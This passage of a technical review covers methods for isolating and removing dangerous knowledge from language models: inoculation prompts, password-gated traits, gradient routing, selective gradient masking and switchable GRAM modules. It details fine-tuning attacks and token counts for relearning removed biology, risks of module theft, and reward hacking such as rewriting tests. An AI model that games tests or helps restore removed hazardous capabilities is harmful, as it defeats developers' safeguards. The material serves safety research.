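| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation helped in every case, and in several its results came close to those from training on clean data, though not for financial advice. Emergent misalignment also fell, for example from 29.3% to 10.6% after training on medical advice, and the models mostly kept more of the wanted trait. However, when Dymkiewicz and colleagues let examples with the unwanted trait into the clean group, the trait returned under ordinary prompts. Clean examples that wrongly received the inoculation prompt did little harm.

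The exact inoculation prompt can still bring out the trait. In the test with capitals, that prompt produced a score of 90.6, while other requests for capitals averaged only 14.0. The trigger had narrowed so much that a tester who asked for capitals in different words could have concluded that the model had nearly lost the habit.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this remaining access by replacing up to half of the training answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which reduced the trait roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also trained models to show the trait mainly when the inoculation prompt contained a particular password, which a provider could delete from unauthorized users' requests. This is close to switching off a module, except that the trait stays in the base model's weights, and anyone with both the weights and the password can use it.

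### Findings that carry over to separable parameters

The small residue in GPT-4o suggests that benign training partly corrects a trait tied to a prompt cue, because prompts with and without the cue share features. A masked module gets no such correction, so a developer who masks one, fine-tunes the base model on harmless data and gets a clean test result learns nothing about what the module still contains.

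The warning about test contexts applies to leakage. If a module is meant to absorb insecure coding but the base model learns some of it too, the leaked behavior may appear only in conversations about code. Tests with the module off should therefore include harmless prompts that resemble the module's training data, as the trigger tests on inoculation adapters did.

The stored behaviour is much easier to activate by accident when the cue is text. An innocent system prompt can put a model into a state close to the one it was in during inoculated training, and the trait partly returns. A prompt can't switch a module on or off unless the provider's software lets a request do so, and it can't restore deleted weights. It can still bring out behaviour that has leaked into the base model or that the base model was already capable of.

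The remedy of restoring the cue does not carry over well to modules. The equivalent would be to switch the module on and train the whole model to give harmless answers, but the base model might then only learn to cancel the module, as in the earlier example with w and s. Deleting the module is simpler if nobody needs it. If someone does, such as a vaccine laboratory, this training would damage the module the developer wants to keep.

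Kwon and colleagues' measure could be modified to test a discarded adapter. A developer would record the model's hidden states with the adapter attached, then look for prompts that produce similar states without it. If such prompts exist and bring out the trait, the model can still produce the same behaviour after the adapter is deleted.

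## Zeroing the parameters that hold a body of knowledge

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of that name, in which the developer labels the examples that contain unwanted knowledge, lets them update only a reserved region of the model, and removes that region after training. This directly controls what the rest of the model learns, whereas an inoculation adapter influences it only indirectly, by reducing the error on unwanted examples.

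### Expand, route, ablate

*Gradient Routing*'s procedure for language models has three steps. The developer first adds new neurons to some layers. The model then trains from scratch, with all neurons taking part in every prediction, but the original neurons in those layers have a reduced or even negative learning rate on selected words in the unwanted texts. Most of what the model learns from those words therefore ends up in the new neurons, which the developer finally ablates. The paper calls this last step deletion, and a forum post about the paper explains that it means setting the parameters to zero.

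Cloud and colleagues compared their method with data filtering and with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented RMU, which fine-tunes a trained model to shift one layer's activations towards random directions when it processes texts on the unwanted subject. A second objective keeps the activations for other texts close to their original values.

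The first test used a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories. About a fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, and these were the unwanted ones. Cloud and colleagues removed the new neurons, used a few training steps on other stories to repair the model, and then retrained it on 64 unwanted stories. When every unwanted story had a label, the model trained on filtered data resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did only about as well as RMU, after correcting for the general damage it did to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing resisted retraining better than filtering did, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary stories.

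In a model with 700 million parameters, training routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by even more, 1.94, on general web text. After 32 steps of repair on general text and 20 steps of training on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts and 0.03 higher on general text. Most of the initial effect was therefore damage to the whole model. The larger remaining increase on virology texts is evidence that some knowledge was removed, but training on two examples is a very weak attack.

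### Absorption

Gradient routing is useful mainly because labels are incomplete. If a developer could label every unwanted example, it would be simpler to leave them all out of training. Cloud and colleagues found that knowledge from unlabelled examples of the same kind also tended to end up in the reserved region, an effect they call absorption.

The proposed explanation is that labelled examples build features in the reserved region that help predict the unwanted texts. Because the region is also active when the model reads an unlabelled text on the same subject, those features reduce the prediction error there too, and the rest of the model has less error to learn from.

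In the one-weight example, suppose four fifths of the harmful examples are labelled and update only the module's weight s, while the unlabelled fifth update both s and the base weight w. Since w receives gradients from only a fifth as many harmful examples as s, training ends at about s = 0.83 and w = 0.17. If the developer filters out the labelled examples instead, w alone has to produce the harmful answer, and training on the unlabelled fifth eventually raises it to 1.

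Absorption depends on the region being active for unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix layers, an older design that gives each kind of text its own block of neurons and runs only one block at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the block for ordinary stories, so the forest block could not reduce the model's errors on them. Removing the forest block improved the model's predictions of forest stories, unless every forest story had a label.

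In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption can therefore draw in related material that the developer did not mean to include.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in December 2025. The module occupies part of every layer from the start of training. In the bilingual model, it has 64 neurons and one attention head per layer, the same as in the larger Wikipedia model, although the bilingual model has only 2,048 neurons per layer. The module includes each reserved neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. It also includes the matrices that compute the reserved head's queries, keys and values, and the part of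 the output matrix that passes on the head's result.

Everything else belongs to the base model, normally including the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. In the bilingual test, however, Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the embeddings because many Spanish tokens never occur in English.

They divide the training data into three groups and apply a different rule to each:

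| Training data | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole model | Module only |
| Labelled as safe | Base model, with the module set to zero | Base model only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Both |

The rule for safe examples trains the base model to work without the module, which should limit the kind of general damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. The rule for unlabelled examples makes absorption possible, because the module helps predict any unwanted material among them. Most of the ordinary text goes into this unlabelled group (75% of the English stories in the first experiment and 90% of the non-biology text in the second). After training, the developer sets all the module's parameters to zero.

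### Where to block the gradient

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations, the intermediate values passing through the network. Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient as usual, then discard those for the base parameters before the optimizer uses them. The difference is easiest to see in a single base-model neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. As in the earlier two-weight example, the gradient on a is b times the error, and the gradient on b is a times the error.

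Masking the gradient at the neuron's activation stops the signal before it reaches the weight a, but does not protect b, the weight between the activation and the output. If a is 0.5 and the error is −1, a step of size 0.1 raises b by 0.05, so the unwanted example still changes the base model slightly. Masking the parameter gradients sets the gradients for both a and b to zero.

Cloud and colleagues also masked only some layers, so the other layers learned freely from the labelled examples. Shilov and colleagues mask every layer. Another drawback of activation masking is that it cuts the signal that would have travelled back through the masked neurons, so the module's parameters in earlier layers learn from altered gradients.

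Roland and colleagues used separate optimizers for the base model and the module, as they report Shilov and colleagues did. This would let a developer skip the base model's optimizer when only the module should learn, so that earlier gradients and weight decay do not change the base weights.

Shilov and colleagues compared the variants on Wikipedia. When they masked activations as Cloud and colleagues had, the finished model had about the same losses on biology and on other subjects as a model trained on filtered data had after 20% of its training. Shilov and colleagues also tried masking parameter gradients while letting biology text update some of the shared projection or attention weights. These versions predicted general text better, but they retained more biology knowledge when compared at the same general performance.

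### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, consisting of an English collection and its Spanish translation, and then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They varied how much of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The comparison models were trained only on the text that a filter using the same labels would have kept.

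When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the filtered model learned from about 7 million Spanish tokens, and its predictions of Spanish improved noticeably. The masked model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. It also predicted English somewhat worse than the filtered model, with a loss equal to the filtered model's about 80% of the way through training.

Masking removed more Spanish than filtering or the older form of gradient routing at every tested rate of missing labels. Its advantage over filtering was greatest when labels were present for 40% to 80% of the Spanish. It had no advantage with perfect labels, because filtering then leaves no Spanish in the training data.

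Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. They gave a trained model new stories without applying any of the masking rules, and measured the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the module than English stories did. Unlabelled Spanish therefore mainly trains the module, as Cloud and colleagues had proposed, although the gradients on the base parameters differed much less between the languages.

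### Leakage from 8 million to 64 million parameters

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. With 40% unlabelled, a leakage of 0.02 is equivalent to nearly 6 million tokens of Spanish. Filtering always has a leakage of 1 by this measure, because the model learns normally from every example the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement in models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters. Larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled text. The researchers kept the module at 64 neurons and one attention head per layer, so its share of the neurons fell from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest, but it evidently still absorbed Spanish.

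The trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because leakage is a ratio. Shilov and colleagues gave larger models more training data, and the largest received about eight times as much as the smallest. If the base model had learned the same absolute amount of Spanish at both sizes, leakage would still have fallen by a factor of eight. The absolute amount may matter more for dangerous knowledge, since they cite research in which a roughly constant number of malicious examples was enough to influence models of different sizes.

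The leakage figures may also be too low. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without their usual adjustment for artificially improbable words, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. Any artificial increase in the loss on Spanish would then look like successful removal.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, but articles on other subjects also contain biology, so the experiment did not need artificial labelling errors. For comparison, the team trained one model with a weak filter, which drops only the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also drops articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

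They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, meaning how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. On biology, where a high penalty is the aim, the two filters scored 95% and 96% and masking scored 99%. On everything else, a low penalty is better:

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
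| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The paper reports masking's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the computation saved by filtering out biology to train on more text about other subjects. Masking's penalty is therefore larger than 5% when compared with the weak filter, since the masked model's general knowledge is equivalent to 95% of an ordinary training run and the weakly filtered model's to 110%.

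The 38% penalty on related subjects may be partly a result of removing more of the biology they contain. The masked model retained less biology knowledge than the strictly filtered model, even though it trained on all the medical articles and the filtered model trained on none. The module probably absorbed biology from those articles, and perhaps some medicine too.

A later paper, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), reports a possible sign of this. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, applying selective gradient masking during anything from none to all of the training steps. With more masking, the final hidden states for biology moved further from those for general text. The states for medicine, chemistry and environment also moved away, but a quarter to a third as far, even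 though training treated those articles the same way as general text. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the module absorbed unlabelled biology in those articles. They left the module in place, so its output may account for some of the separation.

Shilov and colleagues repeated their experiment with military topics as the unwanted subject. Masking again removed more knowledge of the subject than either filter did when the models retained the same level of other knowledge.

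### How much biology it takes to relearn biology

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the knowledge of biology was really gone by fine-tuning the models on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until the loss on biology fell to that of an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia. Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
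|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model needed seven times as much retraining on biology as the RMU model. RMU was an easy method to beat, because Shilov and colleagues had applied it to a model that already knew biology, and it changed the neurons in only three of the 16 layers. But the masked model also resisted retraining about as well as the filtered models, which had never seen an article labelled as biology. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the gap between 325 and 350 steps may only reflect the interval between measurements.

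An attacker would need about 92 million tokens of biology text, which is about two thirds of the 137 million that the original training data held in Wikipedia's biology articles. The main obstacle is finding that text rather than the computation, since 350 steps of fine-tuning are less than 4% of the 9,689 steps in the original training run. Ordinary biology text is free to download, but it might be much harder to find 92 million tokens on a rare and dangerous technique.

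The masked model was also slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, and a weaker model might learn biology more slowly for that reason alone. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when they were about as good at general text as the masked model. The masked model then needed about as many steps to learn biology as the weakly filtered one. It kept an advantage over the strictly filtered model for roughly the first 100 steps.

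In this second comparison, the masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two followed the same course. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that zeroing had removed some of the biology only superficially. The loss may also have fallen quickly because the base model had never been trained to predict labelled biology articles without the module, and a few steps may have been enough to adjust it to the module's absence. Fine-tuning on other subjects alone might help distinguish the two explanations. If the biology loss still fell quickly, the model would be recovering something it already had, since it would have seen no new biology.

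### Relearning or reactivation

The fine-tuning could change all parameters, including those that Shilov and colleagues had set to zero. But the zeroed parameters almost certainly received no gradient, for the same reason as in the two-weight example with both weights at zero. This argument holds for the activation function GELU, which the models probably use. Wybitul and colleagues describe them as similar to GPT-Neo, an open language model that normally uses GELU. Weight decay doesn't change the zeroed parameters either, because it subtracts a fraction of each parameter's current value, which is zero here.

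This is an inference from the architecture. The paper does not report the values of the module's parameters after fine-tuning, though anyone with the fine-tuned model could check whether they are still zero.

Reactivation could not have restored the biology knowledge, because zeroing had overwritten the stored values. Even if the zeroed neurons had started to learn, they would have learned from the new biology texts like the rest of the network. The figure of 92 million tokens therefore measures relearning, most likely by the base model alone. It is not evidence about a masked module, whose weights would still hold the biology knowledge after 350 steps of fine-tuning.

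The test also set a higher target than the masked model had ever reached. Before zeroing, the complete model with its module had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, meaning it performed about as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. To match the fully trained ordinary model, it had to learn biology that neither the module nor the base model had ever contained. The RMU model only had to recover knowledge it had once contained. The higher target does not affect the comparison with the filtered models, but it means that the step count partly measures new learning. Counting the steps needed to return to the model's own level before zeroing would measure recovery more directly.

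Shilov and colleagues found looser settings that let the module learn more. They gave it 256 neurons per layer and let training on biology update the embeddings and the neurons' shared output weights. This cut the penalty on biology before zeroing to 30%, but the penalty after zeroing was 88% instead of 99%, so more biology knowledge remained in the base model. They report the fine-tuning test only for the stricter settings, so we don't know how much fine-tuning a model trained with the looser ones would need to relearn biology. A developer who wants to keep a useful module for authorised users would probably choose the looser settings.

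### Adding unlearning to gradient routing

In a test where every unwanted story was labelled, Cloud and colleagues removed the reserved neurons from their small story model and then applied RMU. The combination resisted retraining on 64 stories better than either method alone. This makes sense if RMU disrupts some of the unwanted knowledge that has leaked into the base model.

Wybitul and colleagues provide indirect support. They applied three unlearning methods to their six Wikipedia models and measured the damage to general knowledge once the biology loss had risen by 0.4. With RMU and with a method that directly trains the model to predict biology badly, the damage was about four times smaller in the models with the most gradient masking than in the ordinary model. With the third method, it was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped.

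The module was never zeroed, so the unlearning methods may have succeeded partly by disrupting it, which zeroing would do more simply and more thoroughly. The models were not retrained on biology afterwards, so the results cover the side effects of unlearning but not how long it lasts.

### Small models and the limits of loss

Zeroing the module slowed relearning but did not prevent it, since every model in the Wikipedia test eventually reached the ordinary model's loss. Filtering has the same limit. Roland and colleagues, who have extended gradient routing to models with 5 billion parameters, expect that enough new data would restore some of the removed knowledge even to a filtered model.

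The figure of 92 million tokens comes from a model with 254 million parameters and may not hold for a large one. Large models learn more from each example, which could reduce the amount of text an attacker needs and make unlabelled examples more dangerous during the original training. The fall in the leakage ratio as models grew suggests the opposite, but Shilov and colleagues measured it only in bilingual models of up to 64 million parameters. They did not run the fine-tuning test on those models, so the paper has no experiment relating the amount of leakage to the speed of relearning.

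A high average loss on biology could also come from a few tokens that the model has become extremely bad at predicting. Shilov and colleagues checked for this after zeroing and found moderately higher losses across many biology tokens, as expected if the knowledge was broadly removed. But a model that matches the ordinary model's loss after fine-tuning has not necessarily regained the same facts, because some of the improvement could come from learning the vocabulary and style of biology articles.

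An attacker who has the missing information may not need to fine-tune the model, because they can put the information in the prompt and ask the model to reason from it. Models trained on filtered data are known to be vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of a model with a zeroed module.

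## Optional modules for dual-use knowledge

Zeroing a module removes its knowledge for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. A developer could train a second model for the laboratory, but would have to pay for another full training run. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, instead keep the module and switch it on or off for each user. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A GRAM model has a base model, called the core, and one small module for each sensitive subject. With four modules, a single training run gives sixteen combinations, whereas data filtering would need sixteen runs to cover them all.

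### Training batch by batch

Each module consists of extra neurons in every layer. In the 800-million-parameter model, a layer has 6,400 base neurons and 640 for each module, so each module has about 49 million parameters across 24 layers. On a batch of virology text, each layer adds the outputs of the base model and the virology module, and the other modules stay off. The virology module learns from every such batch, but the base model learns from each one only with a probability that Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread and set to 0.5 in this experiment.

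On each batch of general text, the program always runs and updates the base model. With a second probability, core robustness, set here to 0.2, it also runs one module chosen at random. This prepares the base model to work with or without a module attached.

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, half of the batches | Base model and virology module | Both |
| Virology, the other half | Base model and virology module | Virology module |
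| General text, 80% of the batches | Base model | Base model |
| General text, 20% of the batches | Base model and a random module | Base model |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler rule that freezes the general weights whenever the model trains on virology text, which would leave much less opportunity for leakage.

### How the compute ratio works

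Roland and colleagues report nearly all their results as compute ratios. For each subject, they record the loss of an ordinary model about a hundred times while it trains on all the data, and fit a curve to these points:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the training step, and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. Turning the formula around gives the step at which the ordinary model reached any particular loss ℓ:

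s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this step for the tested model's loss, divided by the same quantity for the ordinary model's final loss.

Suppose that A is 10, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, and that the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, reaching a final loss of 3.71. If a model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.98, the formula gives (10/3.98)¹⁰, or about 10,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.5. A loss of 4.27 corresponds to about 5,000 steps and a ratio of 0.25. The first increase in loss, of 0.27, lowers the ratio by 0.5, while the second, of 0.29, lowers it by only 0.25.

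A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean the model has half the knowledge, since much of its score may come from general English. Ratios can also exceed 1, because the fitted curve keeps falling after the ordinary model's training ends.

### Separation when half the batches update the base model

In the one-weight example, the base weight w now receives half as many virology updates as the module's weight s. Separation should fail if only virology texts use w. With a target of 1, training then ends at w = 1/3 and s = 2/3, so a third of the behaviour leaks into the base model. Separation can survive if general text also uses w, with the module off and a target of 0, because training on general text moves w back towards 0. The only solution that fits both kinds of text is w = 0 and s = 1.

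The 800-million-parameter model was trained on about 400 times as many general tokens as virology tokens. Most of the base model's features therefore had to keep working for general text, and the virology batches could change them only in ways that did not do much harm to performance on that text. Leakage is more likely in features that rarely matter outside virology, which may be the ones a developer most wants to keep out of the base model.

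Roland and colleagues measured the effect of auxiliary spread in a smaller test with 26-million-parameter models and children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories about a deadline, had their own modules. One test story begins with a boy waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. He finds a small alien in his yard when the alien module is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

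The table gives compute ratios for different settings of auxiliary spread. The middle row comes from the main story experiment. The last column shows the removed topics after 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 text sequences from each topic.

| Share of topic batches that update the base model | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
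| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

More updates to the base model improved everything the developer wanted to keep, but also left more knowledge of the removed topics in the base model. When every topic batch updated the base model, switching the modules off still lowered the score to 0.89, because the modules had learned part of the material. A little fine-tuning then brought it back to 0.97. A developer who measured only the score with the modules off would have underestimated how much the base model contained.

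A setting of 0.3 gave about the same protection as filtering, which scored 0.78 before fine-tuning and 0.87 after. The sweep does not show how much leaks at 0.5 in the larger experiment, where the sensitive subjects made up 1% of the data, compared with four of 48 topics in the sweep.

The other probability, core robustness, sets how often general stories run with a module attached during training. At 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. At 1, the base model came to depend on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the model scored about 0.93 with or without a module, though the modules became slightly worse at their own topics.

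### Four subjects in an 800-million-parameter model

The larger experiment used about 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages and program code. The four modules learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The training text for three of the subjects consisted of scientific papers, so Roland and colleagues also put 160 million tokens of other papers into the general data. Without them, a module might have seemed to have learned virology when it had mainly learned how papers are laid out.

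They compared GRAM with three other methods. For filtering, they trained five models, one on general text alone and four that each added one subject. For the LoRA branches, they trained a base model on general text, froze it, and trained one adapter per subject on a mixture of subject and general text. For MaxEnt, a conventional unlearning method, they took a model trained on everything and made its predictions on the removed subjects as uncertain as possible while trying to preserve its other knowledge.

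Roland and colleagues started the fine-tuning test from a copy of each model with the subject removed. The attacker's data were 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from that subject's training texts, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the full model's training data on the subject. They trained the copy on this data for up to 200 passes at a quarter of the original peak learning rate, stopping early once the loss on held-out texts no longer improved. They reported the best loss reached, which favours the attacker because overfitting in later passes can't make the model look safer than it was.

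These are the average compute ratios over the five combinations:

| Method | General text | Kept subject | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA branches | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt scored lowest on the removed subjects until fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge but left it in the weights, much as RMU seems to have done with biology in the Wikipedia model.

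GRAM resisted the attack far better than MaxEnt, though not quite as well as filtering. Its score rose by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering and the LoRA branches, and the gap in the final scores is larger than the margins of error. Anthropic describes GRAM's resistance as about equal to filtering's, which is fair given how small the difference is. The gap most likely arose because half of the subject batches updated GRAM's base model, while the base models in the other two methods had never trained on the removed subjects.

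Scores vary widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. General web text and code probably teach a model a good deal about computer security but very little about Lisp. If a subject's score depends little on which other module is on, the overall average of 0.54 implies a virology score of about 0.7 with the virology module off.

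Roland and colleagues also measured the loss on individual words in a sentence about dormant herpes infection. Switching the module off raised the loss mainly on specialised terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly changed it on ordinary words. Developers would want this selectivity, but MaxEnt produced the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or suppressed.

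### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes and gave larger models proportionally more data. All these models kept virology, and the removed subjects were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. (The summary on the Roland and colleagues blog post describes the trend as one for removed virology, but virology was the subject these models retained.) The table gives average compute ratios on the three removed subjects:

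| Parameters | GRAM | GRAM after fine-tuning | Filtering | Filtering after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 100 million | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 200 million | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 400 million | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

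The LoRA branches scored slightly lower than filtering at every size, both before and after fine-tuning.

Removal seems to work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject is mostly general language learning, which it can also get from other text, while a larger model's progress depends more on text about the subject itself. But each score is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A score of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters corresponds to an ordinary model trained on about 100 million tokens on a subject, while 0.70 at 50 million parameters corresponds to fewer than 2 million.

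The trend after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every model size. That was about 22% of the original data on a subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, which had 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues therefore expected the scores before and after fine-tuning to converge. Matching the 22% share for the largest model would have taken more than 50 million tokens per subject.

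The two largest sizes also had only one run each, and the training program changed at 5 billion parameters. Large models are trained by adding up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, this mixed gradients from general text into the modules and weakened them. The corrected program keeps the gradients separate by running any part that should not learn on a temporary copy of its parameters. In a 200-million-parameter model, the correction raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed subjects almost unchanged.

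The smaller models had extra emphasis on subject data to make up for the mixing. Roland and colleagues kept that emphasis at 5 billion parameters, although the new program made it unnecessary, and the virology score rose to 1.51. GRAM also caught up with filtering after fine-tuning at this size, so the new program may have contributed.

### Half of the labels missing

In another test, Roland and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models with the labels removed from half of the data. GRAM ran and updated the base model and all four modules on every unlabelled batch. Filtering and the LoRA branches treated unlabelled text as general text, so their base models learned the sensitive subjects from it.

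| Method | General text | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed much more than the other methods. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. Fine-tuning then eliminated nearly two thirds of GRAM's advantage over filtering. The filtered model gained nothing from the same fine-tuning, presumably because it had already been trained on about 10 million unlabelled tokens on each subject and half a million more added little.

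GRAM still had the lowest score after the attack, so it is the better choice when many labels are missing. But the missing labels were random, whereas a real classifier would more often miss unusual texts, such as a virology method described in a chemistry paper. The virology module might not absorb those as well. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions for future research.

### GRAM or LoRA branches

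With complete labels, LoRA branches did about as well as GRAM and resisted fine-tuning slightly better. In an earlier abstract, which covered models of up to 2 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues called the method GR-MoE and claimed that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the later version, LoRA with an optimised data mixture is a strong competitor.

The module's architecture seems to matter little. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM modules as LoRA adapters and the branches from extra neurons in 100-million-parameter models, the results depended mainly on the training procedure.

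The methods differed more when several modules ran together. When all labels were present, GRAM never trained with more than one subject module on at once. Even so, with all four on, its virology score fell from 0.99 to 0.95 and its general text score from 0.96 to 0.90. With four LoRA adapters attached, virology fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and general text from 0.95 to 0.76. A provider whose customers need several subjects at once therefore has a reason to prefer GRAM, although Roland and colleagues do not know why its modules combine better.

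The LoRA result is also relevant to erasure. The virology adapter worked much less well when three other adapters were added, even though its own weights and the frozen base model stayed the same. Fine-tuning the base model could disturb an adapter in a similar way, and GRAM modules may tolerate such changes better, but this test can't establish either because it didn't change the base weights.

### An attacker with more data

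Fine-tuning on half a million tokens is a small attack, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover part of a removed capability. Shilov and colleagues' masked model needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to reach the ordinary model's loss, but the models and subjects differ too much to compare the two results directly.

The LoRA branches better indicate what a larger attack could do. Each added an adapter to a base model that had never been trained on the subject, and the adapter was trained on that subject's data mixed with general text. This is close to what an attacker with plenty of data would do to a filtered model. At 800 million parameters, about 40 million tokens of virology were enough for a score of 0.95. At 5 billion parameters, the branch received about 250 million tokens and scored 1.05. The larger model was therefore no harder to teach when the adapter's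 data grew in proportion to the model's original training data.

Those tokens were only 0.25% of the original training data in both cases, so the amount of computation would be small compared with training the model. Published virology papers are also easy to collect.

An attacker might also put the missing material into the prompt. In the discussion under a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would stay useful once models can keep learning or infer missing knowledge. The reply was that a provider of a closed model can monitor prompts, and that processing millions of tokens of virology each time costs the attacker more than using a model already trained on the subject. Monitoring does not help when the weights are open, because the attacker can run the model without the provider.

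### The stored module as a target

Switching the virology module back on restores a score of about 0.98, while the fine-tuning attack raised the average score on removed subjects only to 0.63. For a provider that stores its modules, controlling the switch and the files therefore matters more than resistance to fine-tuning.

The virology module is also a small file. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 100 megabytes in the 800-million-parameter model and 700 megabytes in the 5-billion-parameter one. If the developer has published the base model and kept the module private, a thief needs only this file, and the developer can't take back a stolen copy.

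A provider that uses filtering still faces this risk if it wants to serve vaccine laboratories, because it has to store a second model trained on virology. GRAM has its own risk when one copy of the model serves everyone. The software has to set the right switches for every request, and a mistake or an intruder could turn on the virology module for the wrong user. Anthropic describes a safer arrangement in which the provider deletes the module from ordinary deployments and keeps it only in trusted ones. This requires running separate copies of the base model, but a faulty switch on a public server can't turn on a module that has been deleted.

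Knowledge can also leak through fine-tuning services. If an authorised laboratory trains the whole model on its own virology papers with the module on, every batch updates the base model, as in the last row of the story sweep, where fine-tuning recovered almost everything after the modules were off. A provider can avoid passing that knowledge on to others by freezing the base model during the laboratory's training, or by serving the resulting version only to the laboratory.

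Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raises the same problem for the developer. If the modules are on during this stage, the base model may learn some of their subjects from the training answers. If they are off, they may fit the base model less well afterwards. Repeating the switch test and the fine-tuning attack on an instruction-tuned GRAM model would measure both effects. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

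## Adapters that collect reward hacking in reinforcement learning

The modules discussed so far learn from fixed training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from whichever attempts earn a reward. Training therefore reinforces a reward hack, such as rewriting the test that checks the answer, as strongly as a real solution.

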